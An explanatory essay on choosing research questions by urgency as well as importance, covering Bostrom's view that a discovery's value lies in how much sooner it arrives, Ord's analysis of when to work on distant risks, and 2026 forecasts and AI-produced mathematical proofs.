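# Choosing research topics by urgency as well as importance

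## What makes a research question important, and what makes it urgent?

Research prioritisation means choosing which questions to study when there aren't enough people, money or years to study them all. Funders do it when they set a budget, and researchers do it whenever they start a project. Most advice on it concerns how much an answer would matter. A smaller body of work, mainly by philosophers and strategists who study humanity's long-term future, also covers when an answer is needed, since some answers are useful only if they arrive in time and others can wait.

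The importance of a question is how much better the world would be if someone answered it well and people used the answer. Its urgency is how much of that value is lost if the answer comes later. Many urgent questions have a deadline, a date or event after which an answer loses most of its value. Some deadlines are definite, such as an election day, but for the largest questions researchers can often only estimate how likely the deadline is to fall at different times over many years.

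Importance and urgency vary independently, so there are four combinations:

| | Urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| More important | Which checks on political power will stop working once AI systems play a large part in society? | How should humanity divide up other galaxies? |
| Less important | Which of two bus routes should a town choose, if its council votes next month? | Who first owned a certain seventeenth-century almanac, now safe in a library? |

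The two questions in the upper row come from *Which questions can't we punt?*, a memo on which questions about AI strategy researchers should postpone. The question of which constitutional checks would fail is urgent because people need the answer before the checks fail. Dividing the galaxies may involve far more value, but that question is less urgent because people will face it only when they have much better means of thinking about it. If the library decides to pulp the almanac in June, the question of who first owned it becomes urgent but no more important.

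Time-management books have popularised the same distinction as a grid of urgent and important tasks, often under President Eisenhower's name.

### How a distant problem can be urgent now

Much of the writing on urgency comes from people who worry about existential risks. Effective Thesis' *Prioritising existential and catastrophic risk reduction*, a guide for students choosing a topic, defines these as events that could cause human extinction or damage humanity's potential so badly that civilisation never fully recovers. Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions may influence the long-term future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered it, according to *Macrostrategy*, an entry on the EA Forum, where members of the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good. In *Macrostrategy research*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours guesses that only dozens of people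 do such work full-time on AI, and says that part of their job is to find out what is most urgent.

The urgency of a research question depends on when someone needs the answer, which can be long before the problem's consequences arrive. A problem that will become critical in a hundred years can sometimes be left for ninety, but not if someone needs the answer sooner.

This can happen when a decision is hard to reverse. *Urgency in the ITN framework*, a discussion of how to compare causes, gives a small-scale example. Campaigners who want to prevent octopus farming have a far easier task while the industry is new than they would five or ten years later, once it is established. The suffering they hope to prevent lies mostly in the future, but research on how to prevent it is worth most today. The same holds on a larger scale wherever an early choice could establish laws, institutions or habits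 that later generations will struggle to undo. The memo *Which questions can't we punt?* therefore treats the search for such choices as timely work, though it would postpone most questions about the later period they affect.

The other way is through an event whose date nobody knows. The leading example in this literature is transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) roughly defines this as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Estimates of when it will arrive are called AI timelines.

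Suppose a research question is worth answering only before some event whose date is uncertain. The question's importance is V, the value of an answer that arrives before the event, and its urgency is measured by P(t), the probability that the event has happened by time t. An answer that arrives at time t then has an expected value of V × (1 − P(t)), so waiting until t loses a share P(t) of the answer's potential value.

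Forecasters disagree widely about P(t). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work without costing vastly more. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. On those numbers, a researcher who leaves an AGI-dependent question until 2039 gives up about a fifth of its expected value.

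Six months later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. A delay of little more than a year would then lose between a third and two thirds of the value. The two forecasts concern slightly different events, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is far too large for definitions to explain. The recent record somewhat favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost every group of forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred. Still, two people could agree on how much a question matters but, because their timelines differ, disagree about whether anyone should drop other work for it.

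### Studying the most time-sensitive phenomena first

An early proposal to rank research by both importance and urgency came out of an essay contest. *How Should Humanity Steer the Future?* (Aguirre, Foster and Merali, 2015) collects fourteen prize-winning entries from the Foundational Questions Institute's 2014 competition. One entry concerns "crucial phenomena", features of the world that play a key part in how human choices affect the size of humanity's future. Size is the future's duration multiplied by its breadth, the quantity of matter, energy and other resources under human control. The author uses size as a rough guide because it is easier to define than goodness, but concedes that a vast future could be worthless, for instance if machines without any experiences had replaced people.

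The essay pictures a game in which Humanity chooses its actions and Nature sets the facts. In some cases, Humanity would play much better if it could see Nature's move first. Some important facts are not urgent to learn. The lifetime of the proton may limit how long anything in the universe can last, but it is hard to think of a decision this decade that depends on it. Facts about how easily an engineered organism could cause a catastrophe are more urgent, because laboratories and regulators already make choices that depend on them. The essay therefore recommends that governments fund scientific research on crucial phenomena, and that they rank the candidates by how large an effect each is likely to have (importance) and how soon people must make the choices that depend on it (urgency).

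Its two examples are humanity's vulnerability to accidents from biological engineering, and the pace of AI improvement together with the ease of misusing AI. The author thought biology was plausibly more urgent because biologists were already creating novel harmful agents, escapes from the most secure laboratories were common, and the chance to regulate new techniques before they spread might soon pass. AI still seemed far from automating its own research, but it might take significantly more work to deal with, which the author saw as a reason to treat it with some urgency too.

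That ranking is out of date. By November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI itself sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This makes AI more urgent, even if it is no more important than before. A ranking by urgency needs revising whenever the expected dates change, even though a ranking by importance can last for decades.

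The essay also gives good reasons to care about both importance and urgency, but no way to weigh one against the other. A funder could not use it to choose between a very important question that bears on a decision thirty years away and a moderately important one that bears on a decision two years away.

### The usual tests and the missing date

The most widely used method for comparing problems in the effective altruism movement does have an exchange rate, because it multiplies its criteria together. It uses three tests:

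- Importance is how good it would be to solve the problem.
- Neglectedness is how little work the problem receives relative to its importance.
- Tractability is how far a given amount of work would move the problem towards a solution.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a quantitative version, with "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability. It measures neglectedness simply by the resources already going into the problem, and arranges the terms so that their units cancel:

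good done per extra worker = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra worker)

The result is an estimate of marginal value, the difference that one more unit of work makes, given what others will do. Suppose that solving a problem completely would lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. A hundred people work on it, and adding another hundred would solve 1% of it. The added hundred would together lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, so each of them would lower it by one in a million.

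Now suppose two problems both have these figures, but governments will settle the first next year and the second in 2090. The calculation gives one in a million for both, because none of its three terms includes a date. *How to factor urgency when comparing problems* raises a more extreme case, infinite ethics, which is the study of how to compare outcomes that contain infinite amounts of value. Infinite ethics scores very high on importance and neglectedness, because its stakes may be infinite and hardly anyone works on it, but nobody needs to solve it this century.

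Most of the trouble comes from the phrase "given what others will do". The calculation includes the hundred people working today but omits everyone who will join them before 2090. 80,000 Hours admits it has no general solution to this, and suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now. It thinks returns to work on a problem most likely diminish logarithmically, so the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total. If the 2090 problem will have received a hundred times as much work as the other by the time its answer matters, a year spent on it now is worth about a hundredth as much. This is why *Which questions can't we punt?* rejects the common argument that an area deserves work because it is important and has historically been neglected. Bostrom similarly values a discovery by how much sooner it arrives than it otherwise would have.

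People who replied in *Urgency in the ITN framework* suggested including urgency in one of the three existing tests, but differed on which one. The most developed suggestion is to measure neglectedness by all the resources a problem will eventually attract, so that an urgent problem is one that too few people will reach in time. This works well for infinite ethics. It works less well for octopus farming, where many campaigners might arrive in ten years and find the industry too strong to stop. In that case the problem has become less tractable, and another reply treated urgency as part of tractability. A third reply tentatively made it part of importance.

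All of these can work, as long as nobody subtracts the same loss twice. Over time, a problem can become more crowded, harder to solve, or less worth solving, and each change affects a different term. The method needs a date for every term: how much good a solution would do if it came by then, how much work others will have done by then, and how much progress will still be possible. With those dates included, the two imaginary problems no longer get the same score.

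Few lists of research questions indicate when the answers will be needed. The guide from Effective Thesis, for example, offers students questions such as how to estimate the value of a "statistical civilisation", the cost an economist would assign to premature human extinction, without indicating when anyone will need the answer. Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists*, a long list for people who prioritise the far future, comes closer. It has a separate heading for timing, with questions about what windows of opportunity there might be, when they will open and close, and how neglectedness will change. But its entries on particular risks have no dates.

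Someone who cannot make progress on a question adds little by working on it, even if the question is important and urgent. Anyone choosing a topic therefore has to weigh their own skill as well as the topic's importance and urgency. 80,000 Hours scores skill separately and calls it "personal fit".

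## What is a discovery worth if someone else would soon have made it?

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people, Bostrom argues for valuing a discovery by how much sooner it arrives. He repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner "was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't". Bostrom calls the remark harsh but thinks there is some truth in it. Olle Häggström reprinted the passage for his fellow mathematicians in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014). He expected it to anger many of them and urged them to read on, because Bostrom does not claim that the medallists' theorems are unimportant.

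### Bringing an answer forward

Bostrom argues that the value of a discovery is the value of having the information sooner, since someone else would usually have made the same discovery later. A mathematician who solves a problem that has defeated many others shows great skill, but if another group would have solved it within the year, the world has probably gained little.

Getting an answer slightly sooner can still be worth a great deal when people use it immediately, as when doctors need a treatment during an epidemic. When other theorists build on the answer, Bostrom says that getting it slightly sooner has great value only if their further work is itself "both important and urgent". Without that condition almost every theorem would qualify, since most theorems help somebody prove another. Suppose a new technique lets one mathematician finish a classification a month early, which lets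 another prove a theorem a month early. Unless somebody needs that theorem soon, the extra month makes little difference at any step.

Bostrom also compares the gain with what the medallist, a world-class mind, might have achieved by working on something else. He suspects that at least some medallists spent their lives on the wrong problem, perhaps one that attracted people mainly because it was famously hard. He makes the same complaint about his own field, academic philosophy, parts of which have no apparent link to existential risk or any practical concern.

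Bostrom accepts that people may have reason to care about the fundamental nature of reality for its own sake. But a superintelligence, or even a moderately enhanced human, would be better at philosophy and mathematics than anyone now alive. He therefore suggests that people could postpone some of the "eternal questions" and work on raising the chance that humanity will have such capable successors.

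Häggström concluded from this that even someone who values mathematics purely for its own sake might advance it most by helping to develop AI or ways of enhancing human thought. One reader took this as a call for more AI research in general, but Häggström doubted that a big push would be wise and did not think Bostrom wanted one. He understood Bostrom's complaint in the book to be that too few AI researchers work on keeping very capable machines safe.

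In a footnote, Bostrom says the claim applies only at the margin, that is, to the next gifted person choosing a topic while thousands of others carry on with pure mathematics. He thinks it is probably very good that some people can follow their curiosity without regard for usefulness, and he does not consider pure mathematics or philosophy especially wasteful by university standards. He suggests only that some of the best minds, once they realise that AI may make their abilities obsolete, might want to move to theoretical problems where it matters whether the answer comes a little sooner.

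Later in the chapter, Bostrom describes the kind of work he would prefer, which Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 29* (2015) summarises for an online reading group. He favours projects that would do good in many scenarios and on many moral views, and projects where extra effort makes a large difference to the result, a criterion close to tractability. Two aims meet both criteria well. One is strategic analysis, above all the search for "crucial considerations", ideas that could change people's views so much that a policy they had thought good turns out to be bad. The other is building capacity, for instance by gathering donors who take the long-term future seriously and can respond to new information. He also lists technical work on AI safety.

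Strategic analysis fits the argument about timing well. If a popular policy does harm, the longer it takes to find out, the longer people pursue it. The preference for projects that do good in many scenarios is harder to defend. A member of the reading group objected that it looks like just a dislike of unknown odds, and that someone trying to do the most good should go by the average outcome. The same reader thought the preference could be justified because people tend to overestimate the benefits of their own projects and underestimate the harms, but pointed out that Bostrom had not made that case.

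Another member thought philosophy was the field that most needed to catch up, because the hardest questions in the book concern what is valuable. Bostrom can accept much of this, since he too thinks some philosophical problems bear on existential risk, but a question's field is a poor guide to how urgent it is.

### The value of the years gained

Bostrom gives no formula in this passage, but it is easy to put his argument into numbers. Suppose a result brings a benefit of b per year from the day it arrives until some distant date T. If it arrives in year t₁, it brings b × (T − t₁) altogether. If the discoverer had done something else, it would have arrived in a later year, t₂, and brought b × (T − t₂). The discoverer added the difference:

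value of the discovery = b × (t₂ − t₁) = benefit per year × years gained

The distant date T has cancelled out, so proving a theorem a year before someone else would have done so adds one year of benefit, even if people use the theorem for ten thousand years.

Suppose a mathematician is choosing between two problems. Solving the first would bring 100 units of benefit a year, but several strong groups are close to a solution, so the mathematician would bring it forward by only two months. That adds 100 × 1/6, or about 17 units. Solving the second would bring 10 units a year, but hardly anyone is working on it, and the mathematician could solve it five years early. That adds 10 × 5, or 50 units. Working on the second problem is therefore worth about three times as much, even though its solution brings a tenth of the yearly benefit. Since five years is thirty times as long as two months, the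 second problem would be the better choice as long as its solution brought more than a thirtieth of the first's yearly benefit.

The yearly benefit can include any value in simply knowing the result, so the formula does not treat pure mathematics as worthless. But it does assume that the benefit begins as soon as the result arrives, and often it begins later. One of Häggström's readers gave the example of the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about grids of numbers that was about a century old when Google used it in its early search engine. A delay of fifty years in proving the theorem would not have hurt Google, but a delay of two hundred years would have mattered. The reader asked who could possibly work out in advance which results to pursue at once and which to leave.

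Häggström agreed that the task is horribly complicated, but replied that researchers cannot avoid it. Someone with no view about which questions matter would have no reason to study the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, rather than whether some arbitrary stretch of the number line contains an odd or even number of primes. This reply shows that people must make such judgements, but not that they can judge dates as well as they judge importance.

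When a question has a deadline, what counts is the chance of having an answer in time:

value of the work = V × (p₁ − p₀)

A researcher adds an expected value of V(p₁ − p₀), where V is the value of an answer that comes before the deadline, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of having one by then with and without the researcher's work on the question. Suppose an answer to a popular question is worth 1,000 units, and one more researcher would raise the chance of having it in time from 90% to 91%. That researcher would add 10 units. If an answer to a neglected question is worth 200 units, and the same person could raise the chance from 20% to 30%, they would add 20 units.

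Sometimes the researcher is fairly sure to succeed but doesn't know when the deadline will fall. If P(t) is the probability that the deadline has passed by time t, then bringing the answer forward from t₂ to t₁ adds V × (P(t₂) − P(t₁)), which is the answer's value multiplied by the chance that the deadline falls between the two dates. The median forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065, so bringing an AGI-dependent answer forward from 2065 to 2039 would gain about 40% of its value.

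Both formulas leave out the people who would otherwise have done the work. Grace's summary mentions this as "replaceability": when one person solves a problem, whoever would have solved it later does something else instead, which a third person might otherwise have done, and so on. Suppose a mathematician spends two years on a proof and saves a rival, who had not yet started, the same two years. The proof arrives earlier, and the rival has two years for other work in place of the two the mathematician spent. This exchange may be worth more than the early proof if the rival moves to a more urgent problem, but it is probably worth little if the rival moves to another famous puzzle.

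### Two proofs on the same day

Häggström noticed a strange consequence of valuing discoveries this way. Parisi's conjecture is a formula for the average cost of the cheapest way to match workers with jobs when the costs are random. Two of his friends, Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund, announced a proof on the same day as Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma, who had used a different approach. To keep the case simple, Häggström assumes that the two groups worked independently, which he says is almost true, and that a second proof adds nothing to the first, which he calls plainly false. He guesses that without either group the conjecture would have stayed open for another ten years.

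Without Linusson and Wästlund's paper, the proof would still have arrived on the same day, so by Bostrom's reckoning their work was worth nothing. The same goes for the other group's. Yet without either paper, the proof would have come ten years later, so together they were worth ten years. Two things are often worth more together than apart, as in Häggström's example of a hot dog and a bun, either of which may be worthless to him alone. But each of these papers contained the whole proof and didn't need the other.

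Nobody knew in advance that both groups would succeed, so perhaps we can avoid concluding that each group's work was worthless by averaging over what the other group might do. Suppose each group had an even chance of finding a proof, and each year of having a proof is worth 1 unit. One group working alone would be worth half of ten years, or 5 units. With both working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%, which is worth 7.5 units. Each group therefore adds 2.5 units to what the other would have achieved alone.

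Part of the puzzle remains, because the groups add 2.5 units each, or 5 in total, but are worth 7.5 together. This gap grows as their chances of success rise. If each has a 90% chance, they are worth 9.9 units together, but each adds 0.9. If both are certain to succeed, neither adds anything, as in Häggström's case.

Averaging gives the right answer to a group deciding whether to join the race. If a rival already has a 90% chance of success, joining adds 0.9 units, and the group should compare that with what it could do elsewhere. But if both groups reason this way and leave, nearly all the value is lost. They can avoid that by talking to each other. A funder who supports both can also count 9 units for the first group and 0.9 for the second.

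Economists have a method for sharing out credit afterwards, called the Shapley value, which averages each group's contribution over the different orders in which the groups might have joined. Here each group gets the average of 9 and 0.9, or 4.95 units, and the two shares add up to 9.9. That seems a fair way to divide a prize, but it would be a bad way to choose a topic, because even the tenth group in a race would get a share of the credit for a proof that was almost certainly coming anyway.

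Something like the Parisi case happened again in September 2026, though the groups were less independent. OpenAI announced that thousands of AI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Just before this, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had published AI-assisted results on related equations. The Korean article *AI Maths Solving a "Threat to Human Intellectual Activity"* (Hong, 2026) reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after word of their work got out, and of imitating an approach that had taken them months to develop. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

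On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). If they would have found it by then without OpenAI's work, OpenAI brought a solution forward by about ten weeks. That is a small gain for such a celebrated result, unless somebody needed it urgently.

### Does it matter who understands the proof?

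Häggström also considered the possibility that the main value of a mathematical discovery lies in the process that leads to it, rather than in the answer, and that ordinary humans have to do the thinking. This was the best objection to Bostrom he could come up with, but it struck him as arbitrary and as a kind of human chauvinism.

He allowed that the argument might work for music or novels, whose audiences may care that a person wrote them, and admitted that he enjoys chess games between computers far less than games between grandmasters. But hardly anyone except professional mathematicians can enjoy the proof of Fermat's last theorem, so using the argument for mathematics is close to asking taxpayers to fund research because mathematicians like doing it.

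One reader replied that mathematicians struggle to understand structures, that theorems are a by-product, and that humanity's task is not to lengthen a list of proven truths. William Thurston made a similar point in 1994, when he said that mathematicians produce "human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026, on mathematics and AI). Häggström accepted that progress includes organising knowledge and passing it on to other sciences, but asked whether unenhanced humans had to do all of that too.

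In the same week as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medallists made a more careful case for understanding, although they were not answering Bostrom. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the ideas, often for years, until students could learn them from a textbook, and some ideas became tools that everybody uses. AI companies can now produce solutions very quickly without any of this. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground", and that ideas from AI will never become part of mathematics unless people are willing to absorb them. By 18 September the declaration had over 7,000 signatures, according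 to *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but would not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) explains that some mathematicians seek understanding mainly to solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding, and he did not want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament was wrong. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in a response published by Proofs and Prompts, accepted that understanding is the true value of mathematics but argued that what counts as understanding changes. For example, the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. It may likewise take "a village" to interpret what an AI system produces.

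Häggström's reply works well against the claim that a theorem is worth less when a machine proves it, but less well against the medallists. People don't come to understand something just because a machine has the right answer. The medallists also have a response to his point about taxpayers, since they trace a path from specialists' insights to tools that the whole population uses. Still, a superintelligence might be excellent at teaching mathematics as well as doing it, and people could then put off much of the understanding too.

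Bostrom's way of counting can accommodate the objection if it dates a proof and people's understanding of the proof separately, since a researcher can bring either forward. It is harder to account for what people learn from problems they fail to solve. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's last theorem at about the age of eleven. He made no progress on the theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and later understood that part of mathematics much better than he would have otherwise. The attempt was plainly worth making, though it didn't bring the proof any closer. This is a good reason for students to work on problems that others will solve first, but a weaker reason for established mathematicians to keep doing so, because people also learn from working on urgent problems.

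### Did the AI proofs of 2026 vindicate the advice to wait?

Within twelve years of Bostrom's book, AI systems had begun to solve open mathematical problems in large numbers. OpenAI released 377 results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* count cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). On 20 November, Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) calls the hypothesis the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

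The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematics library and other Lean users certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Bostrom was right that better-equipped successors might soon take over such questions. A number theorist who had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2016 would have brought the answer forward by ten years, though many people at the time would have guessed fifty or more. The same is true of every open problem that AI can now solve. The problem is as important as it was, but a person who solves it today brings the answer forward by less time than anyone would have expected in 2014, and so adds less value.

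How soon a successor solves a problem depends partly on what people do before then. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. If number theorists had postponed that work, Claude would have had much less to build on, and the proof might have come later or not at all. Bostrom's footnote avoids this objection, because the loss of a few gifted people would probably have made little difference, but the advice gets worse as more people take it.

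Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but not yet why, a sharper gap between answer and understanding than anything the medallists had seen in September. The proof has no readable paper. When Alpöge tried to have one written, it ran to more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres also cites, expects that extracting the ideas will take years. A mathematician who can help with that may bring human understanding forward by much more than one who races an AI system to the next theorem, at least until AI systems become good at explaining their own proofs.

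These results don't show that mathematicians who followed Bostrom's advice in 2014 would have done much good on more urgent problems. That depends on whether talent for number theory carries over to fields such as AI safety, and on whether mathematicians could have made progress on those problems at the time.

AI may also not progress as quickly in philosophy as in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof, but nobody has a comparable way to check an answer about the nature of reality or about what is valuable. The eternal questions may therefore take longer to answer, which on Bostrom's view does little harm. The lack of a check is more serious for philosophical questions that people need to settle while companies are still developing AI. The research organisation Forethought points out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some challenges will arrive before people have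 a superintelligence they could trust to solve them.

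## When should work on a distant problem start?

An answer is of little use after its deadline, but starting work as early as possible isn't always best. An hour of work thirty years before the deadline may do much less good than an hour five years before it, or much more, depending on the kind of work. The philosopher Toby Ord describes five effects that influence when work is most useful in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Nearsightedness is a reason to wait, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth are reasons to start early.

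### Why waiting can make research better

The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness.

Ord imagines someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk was more serious, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she would have depended less on luck if she had done the work later.

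Developments since 2014 give this some support. Ord discusses how ideas about self-improving AI have changed in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). In the older picture, a single program rewrites its own code and becomes superintelligent before anyone can intervene, so its makers have to specify human values perfectly before switching it on. People now expect a more gradual process, in which thousands of researchers and AI systems work together to improve the next systems and can correct some mistakes along the way. A safety plan designed for the older picture would need many changes.

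Waiting helps only if other people will produce the missing information. This happened with AI, where companies built new systems for their own reasons and safety researchers could then study them. If nobody else is studying a risk, it may be no better understood after ten years of waiting.

### Why some work is better done early

Course setting means checking whether an effort is heading in the wrong direction, and changing direction if so. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one existential risk when it should train people who could work on several. The sooner it notices, the fewer people it trains for the wrong job. Ord counts his own essay as course setting.

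Self-improvement is worth doing early because the benefits last. Someone who takes a degree at twenty has more years to use it than someone who takes it at fifty. Ord includes only improvements that need little upkeep, such as skills, better habits or political influence. Organisations can improve themselves too, above all by reducing their risk of collapse.

Growth means using work now to get more work done later. The simplest way is to invest money. At a return of a few percent a year after inflation, the money will pay for twice as much work in two or three decades. Recruiting people can be much faster, since they may recruit others. Ord thinks an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

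In a later essay, Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives two examples of growth from his own experience. In 2009 he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Both examples are successes, so they don't show how often new movements fail.

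Growth also has limits. A movement that expands too quickly may lose its original values or fall apart, and it will eventually run out of people who are easy to interest. If it would have reached the same size anyway, the gain from early recruiting is only the extra work people do by joining sooner, much as the value of a discovery depends on how much sooner it arrives.

Serial depth is the number of steps that people must take one after another. Even a large crew can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper until it has finished the ninth. If research on a risk has many such steps, people who start late can't catch up by hiring more researchers.

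*A note about differential technological development* gives an imaginary case in which making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of these divide into five-year pieces that many people can do at the same time. The other hundred consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish, however many researchers are available. If AGI is 26 years away, work on these four pieces must start within a year. A project that completed all 900 divisible person-years but brought AGI two years closer would guarantee failure, because it would leave only 24 years for the 25-year pieces.

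The note suggests that theoretical work is the most serial, because people may need the right concepts before they can take the next step, and sometimes a new generation has to grow up with a half-finished theory before anyone can complete it. Observing how existing AI systems behave is easier to divide up. One reader objected that the examples of serial work all came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering can go much faster with more people, as in wartime. Another replied that AI safety was not yet an engineering problem, since nobody knew what a solution would involve even in principle.

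Ord is less certain about the need to start serial work early than about the other effects. The examples he knows from business suggest a head start of a couple of years at most, far less than 25 years. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the need to do some work in sequence would still matter if AI systems did the research. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing. But Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied how large the effect is.

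### How much difference timing makes

Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that early work on growth or course setting is worth ten times as much. Both figures are judgements rather than calculations. He says better quantitative models might bring large gains.

Early research could plausibly lose nine tenths of its value. The researcher might choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach to it, someone else might do the work anyway, or later tools might make it much easier. If each of these four possibilities halves the expected value, only a sixteenth is left. If each reduces it by 20%, about 41% is left. The estimate therefore depends on how well people can predict these things, which varies a lot between problems.

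Ord allows some exceptions, in which people should do research directly on a risk at an early stage:

- They may need it to find out whether the risk is credible, or which parts of it to focus on.
- It may give the subject enough academic credibility to attract many more researchers.
- It may help with fundraising and recruitment, because a movement that stays abstract for too long is hard to keep alive.

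In each case, Ord says, the research is worth doing early because it helps with course setting, self-improvement or growth. If a project would teach nobody what to do next and bring in nobody new, Ord's argument is a reason to leave it until later, unless it is the start of a long series of steps.

The exceptions cover much ordinary research, though, because people often find out which approach is wrong by trying it, and good students tend to join a field that already has results. Ord's advice is easier to apply to a whole movement, which can shift its balance between recruiting and research, than to a single researcher whose project does some of both.

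### What changes when the date gets closer

The advice in Ord's 2014 essay depended on having plenty of time. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The median among leading AI researchers was 2050. He concluded that most of the risk was about 25 to 35 years away, and recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, with more research on specific risks in later decades. The best career advice might also change over time, from building the movement, to gaining money and influence for many purposes, to specialist technical work.

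That first decade ended in 2024. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The earlier survey used a slightly different event, but the comparison is still useful. Ord's median is only two years earlier than 2040, but the time left has fallen from 26 years to 12. Even if the forecast had not moved, the case for specific research would have become stronger, because the problem is closer and easier to see, and there is less time to benefit from growth.

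Funders face the same choice when they decide how much to save. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who could spend money on AI safety or invest it and spend more later. When they assumed safety was moderately difficult and the median date for AGI was 2030, the best plan was to spend about 30% of the money each year until 2030. With a median of 2040 this fell to about 12%, and with 2050 to about 10%. They estimated actual spending at no more than 3%. The percentages depend on guesses about how quickly money grows and how soon extra spending stops helping, but at each level of difficulty they tried, the best plan was to spend faster when the median date was earlier.

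### Planning for a date nobody knows

Recruiting people first and doing the research later can fail badly if the problem arrives early. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) makes this point in reply to Ord. If AI arrives late, many people will have had the chance to prepare for it, but if it arrives early, only people already working will have.

Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with AI that arrives "later", between 20 and 70 years away. Like 80,000 Hours, he assumed that the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total, which gives:

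value of work on "soon" ÷ value of work on "later" = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work on "later" ÷ total work on "soon")

Relevance means how well people can now see what will help. He asked a few colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford for estimates. Their median estimates were that "soon" was 0.22 times as likely as "later", that present work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and that "later" would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on "soon" was about three times as valuable as work on "later". Ord treated nearsightedness as a reason to wait, but here it is a reason to aim present research at early arrival.

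A second model allowed for growth by assuming that a 1% increase in the work done so far would remain a 1% increase as the field expanded. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median answer was that "later" had received three times as much. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on "later" was about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay somewhere between them.

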